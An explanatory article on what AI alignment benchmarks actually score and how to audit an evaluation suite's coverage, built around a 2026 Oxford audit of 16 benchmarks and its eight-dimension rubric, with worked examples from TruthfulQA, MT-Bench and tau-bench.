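# Which properties AI alignment benchmarks score, and how to audit the coverage of an evaluation suite

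## What a benchmark scores, and what a coverage audit asks

An alignment benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems on properties such as honesty, safety or helpfulness. Most test large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT. A program, a person or a second model marks the model's responses, and the marks add up to a score. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and other people rely on them when deciding whether to use it.

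A scoring rule can reward something much narrower than the benchmark's name suggests. On one well-known test of truthfulness, for example, a model can get full marks by declining to answer. In a coverage audit, auditors look for such gaps. They first list the properties they consider important, then read the papers, test questions and scoring rules of a set of benchmarks and record which of the listed properties can earn or lose points in each. They do not compare models' scores. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports one such audit, which covers 16 benchmarks.

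### From construct to claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for a more abstract "phenomenon", usually called a construct. Honesty and reasoning are both constructs, and neither can be observed directly. Researchers operationalise a construct by turning it into concrete tasks and a rule for scoring them. The claim is whatever they, or the people who cite them, conclude from the scores.

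Their example is GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short answers to grade-school math word problems, and the metric is exact match with the answer key. A typical claim would be that a model with a high score reasons well about mathematics.

The risky step is going from a score to a claim about the model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, considers a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly. A reader might conclude that the model would do about as well on similar questions, and a larger question set would make that conclusion safer. A reader might also conclude that the model has strong reasoning ability, but adding similar questions wouldn't make this conclusion safer, because the doubt is about whether the questions measure reasoning at all.

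*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a good benchmark to analyze in these terms because its definitions are explicit and people still use it widely. Its construct is truthfulness, and it counts an answer as truthful if the answer asserts nothing false. The standard is literal truth about the real world, so the claim that Libras are friendly counts as false even though an astrologer would accept it.

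Lin and colleagues wrote 817 short questions for the task, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. The questions target what the paper calls imitative falsehoods, which are false statements that a model is likely to produce because they are likely in its training text. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, predicted seven years of bad luck. They also removed questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, which left 437, and then wrote another 380 without testing them. The set is therefore deliberately hard and is not a sample of what people ask chatbots.

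In the main version of the test, the model answers each question with a sentence, a human judge decides whether the answer is true, and the score is the percentage of true answers. "No comment" counts as true, since it asserts nothing false. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a model that gave that reply to every question would be perfectly truthful, so they also score informativeness separately. The best model they tested gave true answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, which means nearly two-thirds of its true answers were uninformative. The one person who took the test as a human baseline scored 94% and 87%.

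A high TruthfulQA score does not show that a model is honest, because honesty ordinarily means saying what one believes, and TruthfulQA cannot test that. The benchmark counts "I don't know" as true even when the model could have given the right answer, because, as Lin and colleagues point out, it would be hard to decide systematically what a model knows. A model can therefore conceal an answer without losing a point. It does lose a point if it repeats a myth because its training text never contained the correction, though that looks more like ignorance than dishonesty. In a 2025 post, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, the TruthfulQA team conceded that the score depends on background knowledge as well as on a truthful orientation, and that the benchmark covers "only a narrow aspect of truthfulness".

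TruthfulQA also has more than one scoring rule. Many people run a multiple-choice version, in which the model only has to pick an answer. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The TruthfulQA team responded with a new version that offers one right and one wrong answer per question. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a basic classifier on six surface features of the new version's answers, such as their length and the number of negations. Without seeing the questions, it could still tell right answers from wrong ones 68.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones.

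These results do not prove that language models take the shortcut. The classifier learned from the benchmark's own answer key, and, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge, the correct answer to a question about a popular myth is often "no". The TruthfulQA team think past scores are probably sound, because nearly all the models they compared did better with two options than with the original longer list. This is weak evidence, since two options also make guessing easier.

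### What counts as a scored property

A coverage audit needs to identify which properties affect a benchmark's score, which is a narrower question than what the benchmark is about. A property may be a stated target of the benchmark or appear in its tasks, but it is a scored property only if its presence or absence changes the score.

GSM8K is claimed to measure multi-step reasoning. But exact match scores only the final answer, so a model that reached the right number through faulty steps would score the same as one that reasoned correctly.

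A benchmark's tasks can include a property that the benchmark doesn't score, as in Rifts. Its material comes from logs of real conversations, many with several turns. But according to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the benchmark scores only the model's next turn, and they don't credit it with testing whether a model keeps track of a long exchange.

Length is one property that IFEval scores directly. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents around 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "write in more than 400 words". An essay of 390 words fails that instruction and one of 410 words passes, regardless of quality.

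The properties being scored are harder to identify when a person picks the winner. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents a public website that ranks models by human preference. A visitor writes a prompt, sees the answers of two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad" (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The visitor might prefer an answer because it cites its sources, is friendly, or is just long. Any of these properties can change the score, even though no rule mentions them and the vote does not record the reason.

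Vishwarupe and colleagues deal with this by giving full credit only where a benchmark explicitly measures the property. That seems the right choice for an audit, since a coder can then justify each code by pointing to a passage in a paper. The drawback is that a code of zero for Chatbot Arena means only that no rule rewards the property, and voters may still reward it.

Some benchmarks replace the human voter with a language model. MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with follow-ups, uses a strong model as its judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that such judges can agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agree with each other. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes Arena-Hard as 500 hard prompts from Chatbot Arena, with a model judge comparing each answer to a baseline answer from another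 model. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, defends it partly by its 98.6% agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings. An Arena-Hard score cited as evidence of helpfulness therefore reflects a model's preferences, which the benchmark's makers checked against the votes of visitors who gave no reasons.

### Coverage as one part of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score gives evidence for claims about the construct. One component is content validity, which Bean and colleagues define as whether the tasks represent all important aspects of the construct. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter gives the example of a "reasoning" benchmark that contains only arithmetic word problems and so misses causal, spatial and analogical reasoning. No statistic will reveal such a gap, so someone who understands the subject has to compare the test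 items with the definition of the construct to see what is missing.

A coverage audit does this for many benchmarks at once. It examines the scoring rules as well as the tasks, because a benchmark's tasks could involve every aspect of honesty while its scoring rule gives credit for only one.

Good coverage does not make a benchmark valid. The Stanford chapter describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose makers copied the problems from a popular tutorial site, and the models that score highest are the ones trained on that site. Even if the problems covered all of programming, the scores would still measure memorisation. Other questions about validity include whether the scores predict an independent measure of the same ability and whether they generalise beyond the test. A benchmark with narrow coverage can still be good. IFEval is a reasonable test of whether a model follows checkable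 instructions, and it becomes a poor one only when someone uses it to support a broader claim.

Researchers also examine benchmarks in other ways, and it is easy to confuse the results with those of a coverage audit:

- Audits of quality and documentation ask whether the makers of a benchmark followed good practice, for instance whether they defined the construct and justified their choice of test items. The Bean review is mainly of this kind. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, do some of each: they assess how 210 safety benchmarks measure risk, and they also sort them by the types of risk covered.
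- Searches for faulty items look for broken questions, wrong answer keys and tests that reject correct solutions. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had a language model inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it flagged major problems in 25.7% of them. Repairing all of these would make the scores more accurate without necessarily adding any property to what the benchmarks score.
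- Statistical studies start from models' scores and ask which benchmarks rise and fall together.

### The Vishwarupe audit and its 16 benchmarks

Varad Vishwarupe, Ivan Flechais, Marina Jirotka and Nigel Shadbolt, of Oxford's computer science department, released their audit in May 2026 as part of a position paper. They argue that tests of a model on its own cannot show whether a system people use is aligned.

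They support this with a medical example. Two clinics deploy the same model. One passes each question straight to the model and returns the first response. The other uses a scaffold (the prompt, memory, tools and interface around a model) that makes the model ask about medical history, current drugs and allergies before it recommends anything. The same question about a drug interaction gets a quick answer in the first clinic and a request for more information in the second. Testing only the model would not reveal this difference.

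This reasoning is hard to fault, but how much it matters in practice depends on what existing benchmarks already score, and some do test how a model behaves with a user over several turns. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore audited which aspects of alignment in deployment current benchmarks score and which they leave out. They divide those aspects into eight dimensions, such as whether a model clarifies a vague request and whether it helps the user check the answer. They had already taken a side in the argument that the audit supports, so their coding deserves a close look. The paper makes this fairly easy by including the rubric and the final codes.

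The main audit has ten benchmarks plus JudgeBench, which Vishwarupe and colleagues included as a control because several of the others rely on language models as judges. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests such judges by which of two responses they prefer. The last five benchmarks in the table were added to answer the objection that ten was too small a sample. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe four of these, CURATe, Rifts, τ-bench and Common Ground, as interactional, meaning that they test how a model takes part in an exchange. They describe the fifth, WildBench, as using requests from real chat logs but scoring a single response.

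| Benchmark | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Answer short questions that invite common misconceptions, without asserting anything false |
| IFEval | Follow instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count |
| MT-Bench | Answer an open-ended question and then a follow-up, to the satisfaction of a model judge |
| Chatbot Arena | Give an answer that a visitor prefers to that of an unnamed rival |
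| Arena-Hard | Give an answer to a hard Chatbot Arena prompt that a model judge prefers to a baseline answer |
| WildBench | Respond to a real user's request and satisfy a checklist specific to that task |
| CURATe | Retain safety-critical facts about a user over several turns and act on them |
| Rifts | Choose the right next move in a conversation, such as asking for clarification |
| τ-bench | Help a simulated user by means of software tools while keeping to a set of policies |
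| Common Ground | Solve a puzzle together with a partner and repair misunderstandings along the way |
| JudgeBench | Act as a judge and pick the better of two responses |
| HELM | Follow instructions and summarise texts (the parts of a broader suite that the audit coded) |
| RewardBench | Act as a reward model, which scores other models' responses |
| MMLU-Pro | Complete language-understanding tasks in a harder version of the older MMLU test |
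| BIG-Bench Hard | Solve especially difficult tasks from the larger BIG-Bench collection |
| SafetyBench | Answer test questions about safety |

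## Choosing the benchmarks and the unit to be coded

The 16 benchmarks in the Vishwarupe audit are a small fraction of those in existence, and whether 16 is enough depends on what the auditors want to claim. To claim that one company never tests whether its model admits uncertainty, they need a complete list of the tests the company cites for that model, which might be only a dozen benchmarks. The main risk is missing some, for instance because the company describes a few in a blog post and the rest in a technical report.

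A claim about "the field" takes more work because the auditors have to define the field (which kinds of AI system, years and places of publication it covers) and then find benchmarks that represent it. In published audits, they have mostly found benchmarks by searching systematically, coding until nothing new turned up, or choosing by hand.

### Systematic search

Bean and colleagues wanted to describe language-model benchmarks in general, so they started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. They kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". Many of these articles only used existing benchmarks to test a new technique. They therefore used GPT-4o mini to screen the titles and abstracts and remove articles that didn't introduce a benchmark, needed audio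 or video, or were mainly about something else. That left 522 articles, of which 29 expert reviewers kept 445.

With this method, readers know what the percentages refer to, and another team could repeat the search. But each filter can lose relevant articles. Bean and colleagues checked the language model against a person's decisions on 50 random articles and found that it had kept eight of the nine relevant ones (89%). The model wrongly rejected one of the 40 articles it removed from this sample. At that rate, it would have wrongly rejected about 40 of the 1,667 articles it removed from the full set, though with such a small check the true number could be anywhere from almost none to about 200.

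Articles that the search missed are a bigger problem. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that they miss benchmarks that companies release without peer review and benchmarks published in specialist venues. A search of conference proceedings can also miss benchmarks like IFEval, which Vishwarupe and colleagues cite as a preprint. Even a large sample can contain few articles on the topic an auditor cares about. Only about 36 of the articles in the Bean review (8.1%) concern alignment.

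A wider search can fill some of these gaps. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) looked for tests of agents, AI systems that act through software tools. They searched four databases, including one of preprints, went through conference proceedings, and followed citations backwards and forwards from three well-known papers. They ended up with 40 benchmarks. Following citations helps when a young field hasn't settled on its vocabulary, but it favours papers that other researchers already cite.

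### Coding until nothing new appears

Yu and colleagues also began with a search, looking through conference papers and preprints for "benchmark" together with a word such as "safety", "alignment", "fairness" or "privacy", and then removed irrelevant papers by hand. Their search terms did not include "honesty" or "truthful", so the search would have missed a paper about honesty that used none of the listed words in its title or abstract.

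They then coded the benchmarks in batches. After 160 benchmarks, the team found no new patterns in how further batches of 10 to 15 specified or measured risks, but continued to 210 to make sure. This stopping rule, called saturation, comes from qualitative research, where an interviewer might stop once new interviews raise no new themes.

Saturation is good evidence that a list of patterns is nearly complete. In a random sample of 210 benchmarks, a pattern found in 1% of benchmarks would have only a 12% chance of never appearing.

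Saturation is not a reason to trust the percentages. Yu and colleagues report that 79% of their benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. If the true share in the field were 60%, the coders would still have met both kinds of benchmark in the first few batches and found nothing new afterwards. The percentage they reported would depend on which benchmarks they happened to code, and saturation does not check this. If they had drawn the 210 benchmarks at random from a complete list, the margin of error on the 79% would be about 5.5 percentage points, but without a random draw nobody can calculate one.

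Yu and colleagues are right to describe their counts, in their limitations section, as "indicative trends rather than precise measurements". Elsewhere they claim too much when they argue that the gaps they found are "systemic rather than artifacts of our particular sample".

### Choosing by hand

Vishwarupe and colleagues chose their benchmarks by hand for relevance to their argument, "not exhaustive coverage". The ten main benchmarks form three tiers. Five, including TruthfulQA and IFEval, are "response-centric", WildBench is the only one in the middle tier, and the other four are interactional.

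Choosing by hand lets auditors include the benchmarks most likely to prove them wrong. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that current benchmarks neglect much of what happens between a user and a model, so including four benchmarks designed around interaction is a serious test of that view. A random sample of ten might have included none of this kind.

The drawback of such a sample is that its percentages mean very little. Interactional benchmarks make up 40% of the main ten because the auditors chose to include them. Vishwarupe and colleagues also call the ten "influential" without giving a criterion, such as a minimum number of citations, so another team could not rebuild the list independently.

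Vishwarupe and colleagues added five benchmarks to answer the charge that ten were too few, and all five fitted the pattern they had already found. This is weaker support than it looks, because few people would expect sets of hard questions such as MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard to score whether a model helps users check its work. Benchmarks designed to score citations or statements of confidence would have tested the pattern harder.

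### Benchmarks, parts of benchmarks or questions

Auditors also have to decide whether to code a whole benchmark, a part of one, or a single question as one unit, and the choice can reverse the result.

Suppose a suite has ten benchmarks. One has 10,000 questions and scores only factual accuracy. The other nine have 100 questions each and score whether the model asks for missing information. Then 90% of the benchmarks score asking for missing information, but only 900 of the 10,900 questions do, or about 8%. Counting benchmarks shows how many of the tests score a property at all, while counting questions shows how much of the testing is devoted to it.

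Real benchmarks differ in size by almost as much. According to the documentation of DeepEval, a software package for running evaluations, the social-bias benchmark BBQ has about 58,000 questions. If all questions were pooled, BBQ would count for about 71 times as much as TruthfulQA.

For most coverage audits, the benchmark is a better unit to code than the individual question. The questions in a benchmark usually share a scoring rule, so coding the same rule 10,000 times adds no evidence. Using the question as the unit makes more sense when the questions test different properties and the auditors want to know how evaluation effort is divided among those properties.

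A whole benchmark is a poor unit to code when it bundles several tests. The Vishwarupe audit counts HELM as one of its 16 benchmarks, but the coders looked at only two parts of it, so HELM's zeros apply only to those parts. Bundling may be common, since about 80% of the entries in the Bean review report separate scores for subsets, although a subset can be as simple as a difficulty level. A sensible approach is to code every part that has its own scoring rule, then report how many benchmarks have at least one part that scores the property.

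A count of benchmarks can also include much of the same material twice, since 42.6% of the benchmarks in the Bean review took at least some of their items from existing ones. But merging related benchmarks isn't always right. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena, yet Vishwarupe and colleagues coded the two differently on three of their eight dimensions because the benchmarks score responses differently. In an audit of scoring rules, a new rule is a good reason to code a benchmark separately.

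### Papers or scoring code

Coders can read the paper that introduced a benchmark, its documentation, the program that calculates the score, or the questions themselves. The coders in the Vishwarupe audit used papers and official documentation, and they copied a supporting quotation for every code above zero. Bean and colleagues also relied on papers, and for one item in their codebook they told reviewers to count only what the paper described and not to look in the dataset.

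Benchmark papers are quick to read and easy to quote, but they leave out details. Moghadasi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, found that none of eight well-known agent benchmark papers fully specified the software environment the tests ran in. This was a pilot with a single coder, so the exact scores he gave the papers matter less than the absence of such basic information.

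Coders who rely on papers may also record what a benchmark is supposed to test instead of what it scores. Li and colleagues give a benchmark primary credit for covering a risk if the risk is one of its stated targets. That is a reasonable way to map a field, but a benchmark doesn't necessarily score all its stated targets.

τ-bench, in which a model serves the customers of an airline or a shop, is a good example of the difference. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the scoring as rigorous, and as capturing both whether the agent understood the task and whether it took the correct actions. But as *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) explains, the scoring program only checks whether the database ends up in the right state and, for some tasks, whether the agent's replies contain certain text.

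In one task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse if it is non-refundable. A refusal leaves the database unchanged, and the task requires no specific text, so an agent that does nothing also passes. Such an agent would pass 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks.

Vishwarupe and colleagues gave τ-bench full marks for workflow realism, partly because company policy affects what counts as success. They support this by quoting a general description of the benchmark. The rating is still defensible, since an agent that wrongly granted the refund would change the database and fail. But a coder who had read only the description might also conclude that τ-bench scores whether the agent explains its refusal, which it doesn't do in this task. The coder would have to apply the scoring rule to actual tasks to find this out.

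Sometimes the scoring code departs from the published method altogether. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared models' accuracy when the correct answer fitted a stereotype with their accuracy when it went against one, and found it was up to 3.4 percentage points higher when the answer fitted. In DeepEval's version of BBQ, the overall score is the share of questions answered correctly. Two models could both score 90% even if one's mistakes all leaned towards stereotypes and the other's were random. An auditor working from the paper could therefore credit a company with measuring the accuracy gap when the version the company ran did not measure it.

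*Auditing the Audit* (2026) documents several mismatches between benchmarks' published methods and how one testing pipeline ran them. TruthfulQA's intended multiple-choice method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the listed answers, but the pipeline had the model write freely and extracted an answer by pattern-matching. It also loaded a version of the test that listed correct answers first, which could reward a model for favouring the first option. The paper describes a corrected pipeline and includes a table showing each benchmark's published scoring method, the method actually used, and the evidence that it works. For XSTest, which tests when models refuse requests, the table gives the evidence as "NONE". A coverage audit could usefully include a similar table.

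Reading every benchmark's code takes time. Wang and colleagues had a language model inspect scoring scripts and data files for tests that were too narrow or didn't match the task. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that a scoring program check exactly what the task statement specifies. Coders can apply the same standard by hand to a few tasks per benchmark.

A small team could code benchmarks from their papers first, then check the scoring scripts for every code above zero and for any zero that the conclusion depends on. When the paper and the scripts disagree, the team should go by the version that produced the scores people are citing. For a claim about the field, that will usually be the benchmark's official release.

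### Decisions to write down before coding

Auditors who settle these questions after seeing some of the codes can steer the result without meaning to. Before they start, they should write down:

- the claim they want to test and the population of benchmarks it refers to
- where they will search, with which words and up to what date, or which documents they will use to list a company's tests
- the rule for including a benchmark and what to do with borderline cases (Li and colleagues kept five resources that were not quite agent benchmarks in a separate group)
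- when they will stop adding benchmarks, and how they will report any they add later
- what they will code as one unit, and how they will combine the codes for parts of a benchmark
- which version of each benchmark they will code, and when a derived benchmark counts separately
- what the coders will read, and which source decides if two of them disagree

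## Writing the scoring rubric

After choosing their benchmarks, auditors need a rubric for coding them. The rubric lists the properties to look for, called dimensions, and gives each one a set of anchors, which define what earns each code. Auditors won't find a gap in the coverage of a property the rubric omits, and a loosely worded anchor can lead them to report a false gap or miss a real one.

### Where the list of properties comes from

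Vishwarupe and colleagues took their eight dimensions from research on how people work with AI systems. Three come from Michael Terry and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that a user and an AI system need to align on what the system should do, how it should do it, and how the user can check the result. Two come at least partly from a review of over 400 papers by Hua Shen and colleagues, which treats alignment as something that people and AI systems maintain by adapting to each other. The other three come from the auditors' own 2026 extended abstract and poster, on how practitioners decide whether to use language models and why collaboration with the models breaks down.

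Drawing the list of properties from theory can reveal one that every benchmark leaves out. None of the 16 benchmarks got any credit for verification support (helping the user check the answer), so auditors who built their list by reading those benchmarks would probably have missed it. However, a list drawn from theory may also include properties that most benchmark makers never promised to test.

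Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, started from the benchmarks instead. They took nine coding benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reported for their newest models, and recorded what each benchmark's paper claims it measures and which metric it uses. This is a good way to check whether benchmarks measure what their papers claim. It can't show that the whole field neglects a property, because it only covers properties that someone claims to measure.

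Auditors can also take their list from a regulation, as the Bench-2-CoP study did with the EU's Code of Practice for AI models. A gap in coverage may then leave a company without evidence that a regulator expects. But the list also omits anything the regulation's drafters overlooked.

Another option is a hazard analysis, which works backwards from a possible harm. In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a user who takes lisinopril for blood pressure asks whether a potassium supplement is safe. Lisinopril makes the body hold on to potassium, so a careless "yes" could be dangerous. The model might give that answer because it didn't check for kidney disease, or because it lost track of a drug the user had mentioned earlier. The user might then accept the answer because it came with no way to verify it. Each failure suggests a property to code. A list built this way is easy to justify,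 but it covers only the harms the analysts thought of.

A rubric from any source benefits from including a few properties that the auditors expect to find. The Vishwarupe rubric has no dimension for accuracy or for following instructions, so TruthfulQA, IFEval, BIG-Bench Hard and JudgeBench get zero on all eight dimensions. Someone who saw only the codes might think these benchmarks score nothing useful. Two extra dimensions would have shown what these benchmarks score and confirmed that the coders could recognise a scored property.

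### The eight dimensions and their anchors

The coders in the Vishwarupe audit gave each benchmark a 0, 1 or 2 on every dimension. Generally, 0 means the property is absent, 1 means its coverage is partial or incidental, and 2 means the benchmark explicitly measures it. The table paraphrases the specific anchors.

| Dimension | 0 | 1 | 2 | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 Specification handling | Treats every request as clear and complete | Some requests are vague or develop over several turns, but clarifying them is incidental | Rewards the model for asking for clarification, resolving ambiguity or explaining its relevant limits | Terry and colleagues |
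| D2 Process steerability | Scores only the final output | Includes some process, such as tool calls or separate steps, but the user has little control over it | Tests whether the user can inspect, limit or redirect how the model works | Terry and colleagues |
| D3 Verification support | Scores only the quality of the answer | Responses include explanations or evidence, but nothing tests whether these help the user | Tests whether the model helps the user check, criticise or understand its output | Terry and colleagues |
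| D4 Multi-turn retention | Has a single turn | Has several turns, but success depends little on the earlier ones | Requires the model to keep track of earlier turns, the user's constraints or the state of the task | Shen and colleagues, in part |
| D5 Grounding | Does not test shared understanding | Later turns depend on information from earlier ones, but the benchmark doesn't score grounding itself | Tests whether the model establishes, maintains or repairs a shared understanding | The auditors' earlier work |
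| D6 Repair burden | Includes no repair of misunderstandings | Includes corrections across turns, but doesn't distinguish who does the work | Measures how the work of repair is divided between user and model | The auditors' earlier work |
| D7 Personalisation | Treats all users alike | Includes some personal context, but it is shallow or short-lived | Requires the model to adapt to a particular user, for instance to lasting personal constraints | Shen and colleagues |
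| D8 Workflow realism | Scores isolated responses or conversations | Includes a workflow or tools, but doesn't really test responsibility, review or policy | Policies, review, limits on authority or accountability affect what counts as success | The auditors' earlier work |

### Rulings on borderline cases

Even detailed anchors leave some cases open, such as whether explanations written by a benchmark's judge count as verification support. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 explains the marks it gives, and WildBench's judge works through a checklist. Vishwarupe and colleagues ruled that these don't count, because D3 covers only things that help the user check an answer, such as citations or a statement of how confident the model is. This seems right, since a patient who asks a chatbot about potassium never sees the judge's notes, and the model being tested didn't write them.

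Vishwarupe and colleagues' decision on chain-of-thought is harder to reconcile with the anchors. Chain-of-thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, and MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard are commonly run with it. It arguably makes the model's process visible (D2) or its answer easier to check (D3), but they reject both arguments because the user can't steer the reasoning and neither benchmark evaluates it as an aid to the user.

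That is a good reason not to give a 2. But the anchors require much less for a 1. "Step decomposition" is enough on D2, and "rationale-like output" is enough on D3, even if the benchmark scores neither. Under a literal reading, a benchmark that relies on chain-of-thought would get a 1 on both. The audit's best-known result, that all 16 benchmarks get a zero on D3, depends on the stricter reading. A looser reading would still support the more important claim that none of the 16 measures verification support.

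The coders also had to separate grounding from memory. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy and later asks for a dessert recipe. A model that leaves out nuts has remembered a fact (D4) about this particular user (D7). If the model instead asks whether the user also avoids coconut, it is checking that they both mean the same thing by "nuts". A benchmark can score 2 on grounding (D5) only if it tests this kind of behaviour. CURATe tests memory, so it gets a 2 on retention and personalisation but only a 1 on grounding. Common Ground gets a 2 on grounding because it measures how partners coordinate and repair misunderstandings.

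### What the pilot changed

Before the full audit, the coders tried the rubric on TruthfulQA and CURATe and found two anchors that didn't clearly separate a 0 from a 1. The grounding anchor was unclear about how to score a benchmark that only required the model to reuse information from an earlier turn. The revised anchor gives this a 1. The repair burden anchor was unclear about whether every revision counted as a repair. Under the revised anchor, a revision counts only if it corrects a problem, not if it elaborates on an answer or changes its style.

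A pilot is meant to find such problems, and it was right to fix them before coding the other benchmarks. But Vishwarupe and colleagues state that the anchors were "frozen before the pilot", which can't be true of the two they changed. They also print only the revised wording, so readers can't tell how large the changes were. It would be better to freeze the anchors after the pilot, publish both versions, and recode the pilot benchmarks with the final one.

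The two pilot benchmarks also tested the rubric only partly. TruthfulQA consists of single questions and scores zero on every dimension. CURATe reaches a 2 only on retention and personalisation, so the coders started the full audit without having applied the top anchor of the other six dimensions to a benchmark that met it. Adding Common Ground and τ-bench to the pilot would have covered three of those six. In the Yu review, two team members coded ten items independently, discussed every difference, and then revised the protocol with the rest of the team. Coding ten items takes more work than coding two, but it gave Yu and colleagues a better chance of meeting awkward cases early.

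### Coding MT-Bench

MT-Bench is a useful example because its codes include a 0, a 1 and a 2, and several are debatable. It has 80 questions in eight categories, such as writing, maths and roleplay, and each question has a fixed follow-up. For one question, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. In the version that gives each model a score, GPT-4 marks each response out of 10, and the model's score is the average of its 160 marks.

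The final codes were as follows.

| Dimension | Code | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| D1 Specification handling | 1 | Follow-ups refine or extend the original request, but clarifying a request is not a target of the benchmark |
| D2 Process steerability | 0 | The judge marks the responses, and the user has no control over how the model produces them |
| D3 Verification support | 0 | GPT-4 explains its marks, but this helps the people running the benchmark and not the model's user |
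| D4 Multi-turn retention | 2 | Every question has a follow-up, and answering it usually requires the first turn |
| D5 Grounding | 1 | Follow-ups rely on information from the first turn, but there are no marks for checking or repairing a shared understanding |
| D6 Repair burden | 0 | Follow-ups ask for something more or something different, and do not correct mistakes |
| D7 Personalisation | 0 | The questions are the same for everyone and involve no particular user |
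| D8 Workflow realism | 0 | There are no company policies, reviews or limits on authority |

One of the maths questions is good evidence for the 2 on retention. The model gets the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and has to find f(2), which is 0. In the second turn, it has to find the x at which f(x) = 0. It needs the function from the first turn to do this, and its first answer already contains the solution. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reports that GPT-4, as the judge, had trouble locating a model's earlier response when it saw the two turns in separate prompts, so the researchers showed it the whole conversation. The judge can therefore notice when a model has lost track. Still, two turns test memory only mildly, and half of the marks are for first responses, which require no memory of earlier turns. The 2 is defensible only because the anchor sets no minimum conversation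 length.

In the pilot, one of the two coders gave MT-Bench a 1 on repair burden. The final code of zero relies on the distinction between correcting a response and elaborating on it. The benchmark's design also supports the zero, because the follow-ups were written before any model had answered, so they can't be reactions to a model's mistakes.

MT-Bench's 1 on specification handling (D1) is more doubtful. Vishwarupe and colleagues say they coded D1 as zero unless a benchmark explicitly evaluates how the model handles an unclear request. MT-Bench doesn't, so it should get a zero under that rule. They cite a sentence about a "predefined follow-up" as evidence, but the main text of the MT-Bench paper contains no such sentence. The sample questions printed there would have been better evidence, since they show requests that develop over two turns.

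MT-Bench arguably also earns a 1 on verification support (D3). One question asks the model to explain how economic indicators are related and how government policies affect them. The follow-up is "Now, explain them again like I'm five." A good response helps the user understand the first answer, and D3 covers understanding as well as checking. Both coders gave MT-Bench a zero on D3, so agreement between coders doesn't rule out this kind of problem.

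### Dimensions that overlap

MT-Bench is coded 1 on specification handling, 2 on retention and 1 on grounding, for a total of 4. All four points come from having a follow-up that depends on the first turn.

Retention and grounding overlap because of how their anchors are defined. A benchmark gets a 2 on retention if the model has to keep track of earlier turns, and at least a 1 on grounding if later turns use information from earlier ones. It is hard to imagine a benchmark that meets only the first condition, and all four benchmarks with a 2 on retention have at least a 1 on grounding.

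Overlap does little harm if auditors report each dimension separately, but it makes totals misleading because benchmarks with several turns get extra points for the same feature. Vishwarupe and colleagues report a total for each benchmark and also average five dimensions, including retention and grounding, into an index of "interaction structure".

They settled on a 1 for Common Ground's specification handling partly because a 2, added to its 2s on grounding and repair, would have counted one ability three times. But Rifts has a 2 on both specification handling and grounding, largely because it tests whether a model asks for clarification. And if auditors lower a code to offset an overlap, readers can no longer tell from that code what the benchmark scores on that dimension.

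It is better to remove the overlap from the definitions. For each pair of dimensions, auditors can try to think of one benchmark that would earn credit only on the first and another that would earn credit only on the second. If they can't think of both, they should merge the dimensions or redefine one of them. In the Vishwarupe rubric, a simple fix would be to score grounding 0 when a benchmark only requires the model to reuse earlier information.

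### Two levels or three

The simplest rubric has two codes, scored and not scored. A third code can distinguish properties that a benchmark's tasks involve but that aren't scored from properties the tasks never involve. This helps anyone who wants to improve a benchmark, since changing a scoring rule is usually easier than writing new tasks.

A middle code also makes results easier to misread. Of the 128 codes in the Vishwarupe audit, 93 are 0, 25 are 1 and 10 are 2. Counting every code above zero as coverage suggests that the benchmarks cover 27% of the possible combinations, while counting only the 2s gives 8%. Only the 8% figure is close to the share of properties that the benchmarks score, because a 1 often means that a property appears without being measured.

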